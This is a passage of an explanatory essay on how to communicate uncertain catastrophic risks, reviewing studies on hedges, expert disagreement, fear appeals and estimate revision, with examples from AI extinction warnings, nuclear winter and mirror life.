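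Speakers can still choose how to describe the disagreement. "Experts are divided about whether AI threatens humanity" suggests that half of them see no danger, while "Estimates run from 0.4% to 3%" describes the same disagreement but makes clear that it is about the size of the risk. If the two sides are very unequal, the speaker should say so. Gustafson and Rice mention an experiment on the supposed link between vaccines and autism, in which a text explaining how the evidence was weighted led people to see less disagreement among scientists, even though it also contained a hedge.

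### Doubts that scientists raise themselves

*Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Torres Vera's summary of research by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke (2022), reports that simply describing research as certain or uncertain had little effect on trust. But researchers who disclosed the uncertainty themselves seemed more objective, while doubts from scientists outside the study had a different effect.

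Two experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review also found gains in trust. In 2008 Jakob Jensen gave 601 students news reports about cancer research. When the reports included caveats and limitations, the students found the scientists and journalists more trustworthy, but no more expert. In 2018 Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues tested 750 people on statements about earthquake risk. Scientists who explained the limits of their estimate won more trust than scientists who just gave the estimate. The earthquake study is closer to existential risk than most, since it concerns a disaster that may not happen.

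These results give speakers a reason to report disagreement before a critic does. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is 10% could say, "Many good forecasters put this below 1%, and here is why I think they're wrong." The audience then learns of the disagreement from the person who might have preferred to hide it. This is an inference, because the studies of disclosure mostly concerned limits in the scientists' own research. Admitting that other experts reject your conclusion could do more damage.

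The effect of admitting doubt may depend on what the audience already believes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting doubt would reduce trust more among people whose beliefs already fit the evidence. This is plausible, since convinced listeners may take the doubt as weakness, while sceptics may take it as fairness. The Cambridge experiment on migration found no such difference, but it measured whether people liked immigration, not whether a figure of 101,000 matched what they believed.

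Claiming that experts all agree can also backfire. Gustafson and Rice describe a study of environmental policy in which people who trusted scientists became more supportive as the reported agreement among experts rose. People who distrusted scientists became less supportive, perhaps because near-total agreement looked to them like collusion. A speaker who tells a suspicious audience that all serious experts fear AI is exaggerating and may not win any support by doing so.

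### A best case and a worst case

Most of these experiments have no worst case, but Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues included one in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019). They showed predictions of sea-level rise to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some people read only that the sea would rise about 4 feet over the next hundred years. Others also read a worst case, and a third group read both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot.

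According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), giving people the best and worst cases for sea-level rise along with the most likely figure raised the share with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points, compared with giving the most likely figure alone. Adding only the worst case did not bring the same gain. Including the best case did not reduce people's concern either, as Howe reports in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that those who read the full range also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

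Half of the participants then read that storm surge "could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways". Among them, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the most likely figure. Gustafson and Rice list the combined message as having no significant effect, so the safest conclusion is that the added sentence cancelled the gain. There is less evidence that it reduced trust in the scientists below the level they would have had if they had admitted no doubt.

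Neither figure is very precise. The three predictions, each with or without the storm-surge sentence, make six combinations. If equal numbers read each one, each group has about 196 people, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of up to 5 points.

Howe and her colleagues conclude that admitting doubt helps only when the doubt has limits. Another possible explanation is that people may have trusted the full range because it was even-handed. It included outcomes both better and worse than expected, whereas the worst case on its own and the sentence about storm surge covered only worse ones. The IPCC's warning that a 2-metre rise "cannot be ruled out" would be vulnerable under either explanation, since it raises only the possibility of a worse outcome and gives no probability.

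People who speak about extinction often can't put limits on their uncertainty, because nobody knows how wrong the existing estimates might be. The storm-surge result suggests that they therefore lose the benefit of giving a range. That is a modest loss, since the alternative is to pretend to know the limits.

### Doubt about the danger, its size or the protection

People can doubt whether something is dangerous at all, how large the danger is, or whether the safeguards work. All three are uncertain for AI. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) tested the effects of expressing each kind of doubt separately on German students, using the possible health effects of mobile phones and power lines.

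In the experiment on doubt about whether a danger exists, 109 students read either that mobile phone radiation can cause headaches or that it is only likely to do so. The word "likely" made the text less clear and raised the students' doubts about the experts' competence from about 4.0 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but it did not make the danger seem smaller.

To test the effect of admitting doubt about the size of a risk, the researchers told 113 students either that power lines might cause 2,400 cases of childhood leukaemia a year worldwide or that they might cause between 100 and 2,400. They expected the lower number to calm people, but it had no significant effect on fear, perceived risk or opinions of the experts. With about 56 students in each group, though, the experiment had only about a three in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

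The last experiment was about the legal limits on radiation from phones. Some of the 122 students read that the limits protect people against proven risks. Others also read that nobody could say conclusively whether the limits protect against possible long-term harm. Reading this raised fear from about 2.1 to 2.7 but did not change the students' trust in the limits.

Wiedemann and colleagues' results could come from how each doubt was worded rather than what it was about. They expressed doubt about the danger's size as a numerical range and the other two doubts in words, and ranges also did better than words in the Cambridge experiments. So we can't conclude from these results that speakers should be firm about whether a danger exists and save their doubts for its size. Explaining that the doubts came from gaps in knowledge didn't help, and it made the text about protection harder to understand.

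### From unemployment to extinction

Almost all this evidence concerns things people can measure, or at least expect to find out. Van der Bles and her colleagues warn that people may struggle more with doubt about the future, and that emotional subjects could produce different reactions.

The doubts also differ in kind. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty about a fact from indirect uncertainty about the evidence behind it. A coin toss, which they use to make a related point, illustrates the difference. After a fair toss, the chance of heads is one half. If a trickster supplied the coin, it might have two heads, so that figure is itself in doubt. A range around an unemployment figure expresses mostly direct uncertainty. With extinction, the larger worry is usually that the whole argument is wrong, which a range doesn't express well.

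One-off experiments also don't show what happens to a speaker's reputation over the years. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied how people judge forecasters once the outcome is known. When an event that had been called improbable happened anyway, forecasters who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had used words. The reverse was true when the event did not happen. People can only judge a forecast that extinction has a 3% chance if extinction hasn't happened, so giving a number may reduce the forecaster's credibility a little. It is still worth giving one, because people misread likelihood words.

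Trust is also different from concern, and neither guarantees action. A listener can believe a careful warning and still decide that a 0.4% risk isn't worth worrying about. In a tap water study that Gustafson and Rice review, admitting gaps in knowledge made people more willing to act, while disagreement reduced their trust in the source. Guo and colleagues found that doubt from limited knowledge slightly improved credibility without significantly changing attitudes. Howe's study is unusual because the same message raised both trust and concern.

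The studies are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) identified 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. *Communicating scientific uncertainties* (2026), an experiment with 1,126 people in Austria on the health risks of microplastics, still calls the evidence on the effects of admitting doubt inconclusive.

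There is a case for openness even if it reduces trust. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* (Brown, de Barra and Earp, 2022) argues that doctors and scientists should normally tell the public how uncertain many treatments are. It cites a review of 363 papers that re-examined established medical practices. In 40% of those papers, the newer practice was found to be no better than what it had replaced. Patients who assumed that those treatments worked had too much trust, and losing some of it would have brought their beliefs closer to the truth. People who believe that experts can calculate the risk of extinction to two decimal places also have too much trust, and would be better informed if they lost some of it.

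### Wording that follows from the evidence

In the table below, "tested" means researchers compared the wording with an alternative, though never in a warning about extinction. "Inferred" means the advice is a reasonable guess from related research.

| Choice of wording | Status |
|---|---|
| Give a best estimate, then a range | Tested on official statistics and sea level |
| Don't say only that a figure "could be higher or lower" | Tested on official statistics |
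| Don't rely on "estimated" or "around" to convey doubt | Tested on official statistics |
| Give a best case along with the worst case | Tested on sea level |
| Say whether the doubt is about the danger's existence, its size or the safeguards | Inferred |
| Report expert disagreement before a critic does | Inferred |
| Present disagreement about size as a range of estimates | Inferred |
| Explain that the range itself could be wrong | Inferred from the duty to be honest; a similar sentence removed the gain in trust in the sea-level study |

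The best estimate matters because people given only a range can pick whichever end suits them. Wiedemann and colleagues mention earlier research in which people treated the top of a range as the most reliable figure, so a listener who hears "0.1% to 10%" may remember only the 10%.

Negative phrasing may also be worth avoiding. Juanchich et al. (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied likelihood phrases that draw attention to an event not happening. This is again an inference, but if their result holds for extinction, "there is a small chance of extinction" would be safer than "extinction is unlikely".

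Suppose that a speaker has written, "Experts are divided about whether AI could wipe us out, and nobody really knows." It is honest, but it presents the disagreement as a quarrel over whether there is any danger, and it puts no limits on the doubt. A better version would be:

> AI could cause human extinction by 2100, though it probably won't. In a 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance at about 0.4% and the typical AI expert at 3%. I lean towards 2%. These are all judgements, and the real risk could be above or below all of them.

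The numbers follow the format that did best in the Cambridge experiments, and the speaker reports the disagreement instead of leaving a critic to raise it. The last sentence, like the storm-surge sentence, admits doubt without putting limits on it, so it may reduce trust somewhat. But "in either direction" keeps it from sounding like a warning that things can only be worse, and leaving the sentence out would make listeners think the experts know more than they do.

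## Choosing words and tone

A speaker who has settled on an estimate and a range still has to decide how the warning should sound. "A 3% chance of an adverse long-term outcome" and "a 3% chance that everyone dies" could describe the same forecast. The second is clearer and more frightening, and some people would object to it for that reason. Researchers have tested frightening messages, often about health, for more than fifty years, and have recently begun to test messages about AI.

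### Keeping "unlikely" next to "awful"

In *Worst Case Scenarios*, Peter Sandman tells speakers never to call a worst case "unlikely" without also calling it "awful", or the reverse. This advice follows from his seesaw model, in which ambivalent listeners focus on whichever point the speaker neglects.

Sandman also suggests a cleverer tactic. A speaker who wants people to worry more can dwell on how unlikely the disaster is and let them reply that it would still be awful. The speaker can then move towards the middle and hope they do the same. He tells readers not to try this if they find it too manipulative, though he argues that it steers people towards a two-sided truth. His defence doesn't cover someone who privately puts the risk at 25% and keeps saying how unlikely it is so that the audience will object, because that person is hiding an opinion the audience would want to know. Speakers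 don't need the tactic if they give equal weight from the start to how unlikely the disaster is and how bad it would be.

The tactic may still fail. Sandman says that people who are already outraged, or determined not to care, won't change how they see the danger, whatever they are told. His evidence about everyone else comes from his experience as a consultant.

His rule also assumes that the worst case is unlikely, which is usually true of factory accidents. But Coxon told the New York council that losing control of AI was more likely than not, so he couldn't add "unlikely" without contradicting himself. A speaker in his position can still serve the rule's purpose by stating the probability in the same sentence as the harm.

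### Graphic about the harm, honest about the odds

Experts often unintentionally make a danger sound milder than they think it is. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulators wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble might explode and cause a meltdown. They told reporters this in such technical language that the reporters took it for a denial. Sandman writes that among themselves, the engineers used phrases like "a humongous amount of core damage".

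When he wrote his guidance in August 2004, health agencies were warning that bird flu could lead to a human pandemic. He searched recent news for bird flu together with "millions" and "deaths", and found seven stories, all about dead birds. He thought the agencies sincerely wanted to alert people, but that many readers didn't know what "pandemic" meant and learned little from hearing that genetic material might "reassort". He wanted officials to mention closed schools, rationed drugs and the difficulty of disposing of the bodies. A short warning along those lines might be:

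> Nobody knows whether this virus will start to spread easily between people. If it does, millions could die, and hospitals would have to choose whom to treat.

Admitting that nobody knows what will happen matters as much as describing the possible deaths. Sandman thinks people may describe the harm as graphically as their ethics allow, but he calls it illegitimate to present the worst case as the most likely outcome or to claim confidence they lack. He also considers it unnecessary, because precautions against a terrible outcome can make sense even if it is fairly unlikely. People who were told that a disaster was probable will feel misled if it doesn't happen, and they will have more reason to than people who were told only how bad it could be.

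He is less worried about exaggerating the harm, since he thinks this doesn't necessarily backfire. Exaggeration may not hurt the speaker's reputation, but that is a poor reason to mislead anyone. A speaker who has reasons to expect a collapse, but calls it extinction because the word is stronger, has misinformed the audience even if nobody finds out. Vivid description can also make people neglect the probability, as Sunstein observed, which is another reason to put the odds right beside it.

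In Sandman's experience, the public forgives false alarms more readily than false reassurance. A smoke alarm that goes off without a fire is a nuisance, but one that stays silent during a fire can kill. He says people know that activists exaggerate and mostly don't mind. Even so, he thinks American intelligence agencies lost credibility over Iraq's missing weapons, as did the Club of Rome, which published *Limits to Growth*, over its 1970s predictions. The smoke alarm comparison also fails for extinction, because nobody would survive to blame those who gave false reassurance.

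People are hard to persuade with warnings partly because they seem to avoid gambles when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses. In experiments that Sandman summarises, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease expected to kill 600 people, and offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one in three chance of saving all 600. In one study, 72% preferred to save the 200. When the researchers described the certain option as 400 deaths, 78% preferred the gamble, although both options leave 400 people dead on average. A precaution requires a definite loss now, such as a tax or a delayed product, to prevent a loss that may never come, so many people would rather accept the risk. Sandman says this preference weakens when the possible loss is extreme, which should help anyone warning about extinction.

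Kahneman and Tversky found that people would pay more for a vaccine that completely prevents one of two equally dangerous diseases than for a vaccine that is 50% effective against both, though both vaccines would save the same number of lives. If a treaty would cut a risk from 3% to 2%, a campaigner should say so, even though a promise to remove the danger would sound more impressive.

### What frightening messages change

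*Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw such a message would score higher than someone in the comparison group about 58% of the time.

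Researcher Dolores Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that she and her colleagues had found "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. But she noted in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that the studies compared people who saw more frightening material with people who saw less, not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. She advised against using fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

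According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some researchers argue that frightening messages make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases. One difficulty is that changing people's attitudes doesn't always change their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart didn't change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments on drivers, quotes two psychologists as saying that fear doesn't predict whether people will "sell their stocks, listen to the weather report, or start running".

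### Giving people something to do

What frightened people do may depend on whether they can see a way to reduce the danger. This is the main idea of the extended parallel process model, which *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* traces to the communication researcher Kim Witte. In her model, people judge how severe a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they also judge whether some action would reduce it and whether they could take that action. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, people may then control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, or control their fear, for example by rejecting the message.

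Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, which is a good reason to name an action. But they found no circumstances in which fear backfired, so their results don't support the stronger claim that a warning without a remedy makes matters worse. Messages also worked better when they asked for a one-time action. Signing a petition qualifies, but getting a treaty agreed might take years of political pressure.

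It is hard to honestly assure people that their actions will help when the danger is extinction. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, but a letter to a legislator about nuclear weapons protects the writer no more than anyone else, and changes the risk by an amount too small to notice. Telling people that their letters will save the world overstates the remedy, which is no better than overstating the danger. It would be more accurate to explain how one letter could matter alongside thousands of others, and to admit that even thousands may not be enough.

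### Dire messages about the climate

Dire warnings about climate change can backfire, according to two experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). In one, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical of global warming after the dire ending. In the other, the researchers strengthened or weaken​ed this belief in 45 people, then showed them all frightening climate videos. The people whose belief had been strengthened were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer argued that people who expect the world to be fair find it hard to accept that innocent children will suffer.

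These experiments are small. The one with the videos had about 22 people in each group, which gave it only slightly better than a one in three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. When small studies do find an effect, they also tend to overestimate its size.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) later ran a far larger test, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tried eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. (Willer was one of the many co-authors.) They randomly assigned people to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a literary passage, with about 5,000 people in each group. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate message on social media, and effort. For the effort measure, people could do up to eight pages of a dull task,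 searching for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the team paid for a tree for each page completed.

Arousing negative emotions increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for policies the most, by 2.6. None of the eleven approaches got people to plant more trees, and four, including arousing negative emotions, seemed to reduce planting.

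Frightened people may have planted fewer trees because they had less time. The approaches that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and people filling in a survey may not stay for an extra task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, some approaches still reduced planting and five others increased it. The contrast between sharing and effort is still useful to anyone writing a warning, because a post can spread by frightening people, and the number of shares is a poor guide to how many of them will do anything laborious.

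No approach in the 63-country test lowered average belief in climate change, though the test doesn't rule out a drop among people with a particular view of the world. A speaker therefore has little reason to soften an accurate description of the danger for fear that the audience as a whole will stop believing in it.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics complain that dire warnings work too well and leave no attention for harms that are already happening. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

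*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

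The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The paper's title slightly overstates these results, but they give the complaint little support.

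However, ratings are poorly suited to showing whether one danger distracts from others. Someone can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time and a newspaper has one front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding or institutional attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks for evidence at each step of critics' argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. Investment and worry may both have grown because of ChatGPT, and more investment wouldn't necessarily mean less attention to bias or fraud. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while calling for self-regulation could distract from present harms. That is a reason to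 watch what executives ask for, but it doesn't mean worried scientists should keep quiet.

### Leading with jobs and children

Some people who take extinction seriously think campaigns should begin with a different topic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that years of prominent warnings about AI and extinction have produced no mass movement. Its explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

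In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last overall, though adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

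This method shows which messages people prefer, not how effective each one is. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition, one theme would still rank last. Nobody in the study signed anything, and there was no control group that saw no message. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a weak sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too.

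Hoes and Gilardi's participants took the danger a little more seriously after reading the extinction headlines, whereas the argument about death would suggest that they'd dismiss them. The two studies are compatible, because people can find a warning believable and still care more about their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did influence the public. They reply that many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people will engage with mass death when they can picture it, so a concrete warning about extinction might work better than an abstract one.

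Concern about jobs has its own weakness as a way to draw people into politics. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even if they mobilised, they might demand better unemployment benefits, which wouldn't make anyone less likely to build a dangerous system. A campaigner can honestly begin with jobs if the campaign is about jobs, but if its purpose is to prevent extinction, people should learn that before they sign up, for much the same reasons Soares gives for stating the danger plainly.

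### An evening at Harvard

Soares has helped to measure how a plain statement affects an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk he gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after.

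Respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up one range from 40–60%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

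| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing.) Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Only two experts changed theirs, and both lowered them. The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence.

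These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Their starting median was 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. So the results can't show how a less interested audience would react. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and nobody knows whether the talk changed their estimates or put them off.

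The survey also had no control group, so Kestin and Soares couldn't compare the audience with similar people who heard something else, such as a talk by a critic or a lecture on pandemics. Some of the change might have come from answering the same question twice within a couple of hours, or from a wish to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The event could still have changed minds, and the gap between newcomers and experts would make sense if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others. But nobody checked whether the newcomers still felt the same a month later.

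The rise in confidence may show that people were updating their beliefs, as Kestin and Soares think, but an hour of argument can also make people surer of a wrong conclusion. Most listeners could not check the answer they left with, and those who knew least gained the most confidence. A speaker who wants more than agreement could end by recommending a good critic.

### What the talking guides recommend

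Organisations that campaign on AI risk publish advice for supporters on discussing it with friends and strangers. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* agree on most points. Both tell people to listen first, begin with what the other person already cares about, use ordinary words, admit uncertainty and end by suggesting an action.

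The advice to name an action has the best support, because Tannenbaum and colleagues' review found that frightening messages worked better when they included statements about efficacy. The Center for AI Safety suggests writing to elected representatives, and cites government testing of AI models as a reason for hope. A speaker who thinks those tests are inadequate should leave them out, since false hope is also misleading. Beginning with the other person's concerns fits Trippenbach and colleagues' results, though their study ranked written messages, not conversations. Even sensible advice can fail, and *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people their carbon footprint, a tactic major environmental organisations promote, did not change their behaviour.

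Plain words help because people can't weigh a danger they don't understand. The Center for AI Safety recommends "human extinction" over "existential risk", which also prevents confusion over what counts as existential. However, everyday words can imply that machines have intentions. Freire and colleagues point out that even a verb like "says" presents ChatGPT as an intentional speaker. ControlAI recommends quoting the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who fears an intelligence that "decides to take control". A listener who doubts that software can decide anything may dismiss the danger. A speaker can give the same warning without raising that doubt by saying that an AI system could take control away from people, whether or not it wants anything.

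The sample lines are less careful than the advice around them. The Center for AI Safety warns against hyperbole but suggests saying there is "a good chance" that people won't be able to control future AI, without giving a number. ControlAI tells supporters to acknowledge uncertainty, then offers a script stating as fact that climate change has become "an existential threat", although researchers still disagree about how likely a climate catastrophe is. It also quotes Amodei putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. In a conversation about existential risk, listeners will probably take that as his estimate for extinction. ControlAI also advises people to "appear calm and reasonable", which is awkward for someone who isn't calm. The Center for AI Safety's suggestion to tell people how you came to be worried seems better,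 because it lets a frightened person sound frightened without presenting fear as evidence.

Coxon's post in September shows what can happen when a warning that follows none of this advice spreads. It had more than 150 million views within two days. In her Fortune article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no incident for regulators to investigate, and so was more likely to cause anxiety than change. She also thought his air of authority had helped the post spread.

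The research on efficacy supports her wish for an action, although nobody has measured what readers of the post went on to do. But a warning can be true and worth hearing before anyone has a remedy, and Sandman tells his clients not to use the lack of a solution as an excuse for silence. Forlini also wanted screenshots and emails, which would be evidence of how the companies behave, not something for readers to do. By October Coxon was asking the companies to slow down, and he could have put that in the original post:

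> I don't know how to make this technology safe, and I don't think my former colleagues do either. I want the companies to slow down until somebody does. If you agree, ask your representative what they would do to make that happen.

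## Saying what would change the assessment, and revising it

Anyone who asks AI companies to slow down until somebody knows how to make their technology safe should also say what evidence would show that somebody does. One supporter might accept a mathematical proof, while another might want ten years without a serious accident. Both support a slowdown today but would stop supporting it at very different times. If they name the evidence in advance, others can debate it early, and nobody can quietly change the standard later.

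### Evidence that moves an estimate both ways

Suppose that in November 2026 a forecaster puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 2%. She says she would go up to 4% if, within a year, outside researchers publish convincing data showing that AI has doubled the speed of research at a leading AI company. She thinks there is a one in five chance that they will. Her estimate then has to fall if they don't, because today's 2% should equal the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If *x* is her estimate without the finding, then

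0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × *x* = 2%,

so *x* is 1.5%. If she planned to stay at 2% without the finding, the average would be 2.4%, and she should already be saying 2.4%.

Her estimate falls by less than it would have risen because she didn't expect the finding. But a forecaster who raises an estimate at every bad sign, and doesn't lower it when bad signs fail to appear, can only become more alarmed. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by treating every quiet year as reassurance and every accident as a special case.

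### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that a nuclear war could freeze much of the world. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the soot would spread around the globe and block sunlight. They calculated that a war of several thousand megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT) could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25 °C. They thought even 100 megatons dropped on cities could seriously disturb the climate. In a companion paper, Sagan and a group of biologists wrote that they couldn't rule out human extinction.

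Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds or oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who described the "double ethical bind", published results from a three-dimensional model in *Foreign Affairs*. They found milder and shorter cooling, and judged the original apocalyptic conclusions extremely unlikely. But they warned that changes in weather could still ruin harvests and starve people in countries far from the fighting. Their result became known as "nuclear autumn", a name that makes the risk of famine easy to overlook.

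Sagan then made a forecast that people could check within months. In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi forces set more than 600 wells on fire. The smoke darkened the sky at midday and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not damage South Asia's harvests. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

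The height of the smoke matters because rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, while soot in the stratosphere can stay for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The Kuwait fires therefore tested an important step in the theory, but they were oil well fires, and a burning city has different fuel and covers a different area. Sagan could have said beforehand how much a failed forecast would lower his estimate for cities, and why it would not lower it to zero. Without that, critics could treat the failure as a refutation of nuclear winter, and supporters could treat it as irrelevant.

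From 2007, Alan Robock and others returned to the subject with modern climate models. They found that a large war would cool both hemispheres within weeks, with the lowest temperatures two or three years later, so part of the 1986 reassurance no longer held. Those results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect on the climate.

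| Claim | What later work found |
|---|---|
| A large war could bring land temperatures down to between −15 and −25 °C | Thompson and Schneider found milder, shorter cooling; later modellers found that severe cooling could last for years |
| Smoke from Kuwait's wells could disrupt farming across South Asia | It did not |
| Enough soot in the stratosphere would cool the climate and damage harvests worldwide | Later climate models support this |
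| Burning cities would put enough soot there | Researchers still disagree |

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. Their committee found that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's arsenals could supply. Some also assumed a country would fire everything it had, while the committee thought about half was more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but added that the real number in each could be much lower or higher.

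The committee did no modelling and did not connect its scenarios to particular outcomes. It said uncertainty builds up at every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and that two of the weakest parts were the fires and their emissions, and people's responses. Suppose three quantities (how much burns, how much soot that makes, and how much of it reaches the stratosphere) could each be half or double the best guess. The soot in the stratosphere could then be anything from an eighth to eight times the best guess, so the uncertainty is no particular reason to expect a mild result.

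To narrow the uncertainty, the committee wanted several teams to run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. Someone who warns about nuclear winter could then promise to raise their estimate of the risk if most of the models predicted that the soot would reach the stratosphere, and to lower it if most predicted that it wouldn't.

Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the Academies had advised focusing less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". This contrast is confusing because an extreme case can also be possible. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) used the phrase "Scientists Are Divided", which is true but leaves out what they disagree about. It would be better to say that scientists broadly agree that soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but disagree about how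 much soot a war would put there.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned about mirror life in *Confronting risks of mirror life* and included a condition for changing their minds. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody can make them yet, but the 38 scientists thought these bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. They couldn't rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a substantial fraction of species, including humans.

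They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, so they had already revised their views before issuing the warning. They expected the ability to make mirror life to be at least a decade away. Two of them, writing later in Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years, or roughly 2034 to 2054 counting from the original warning.

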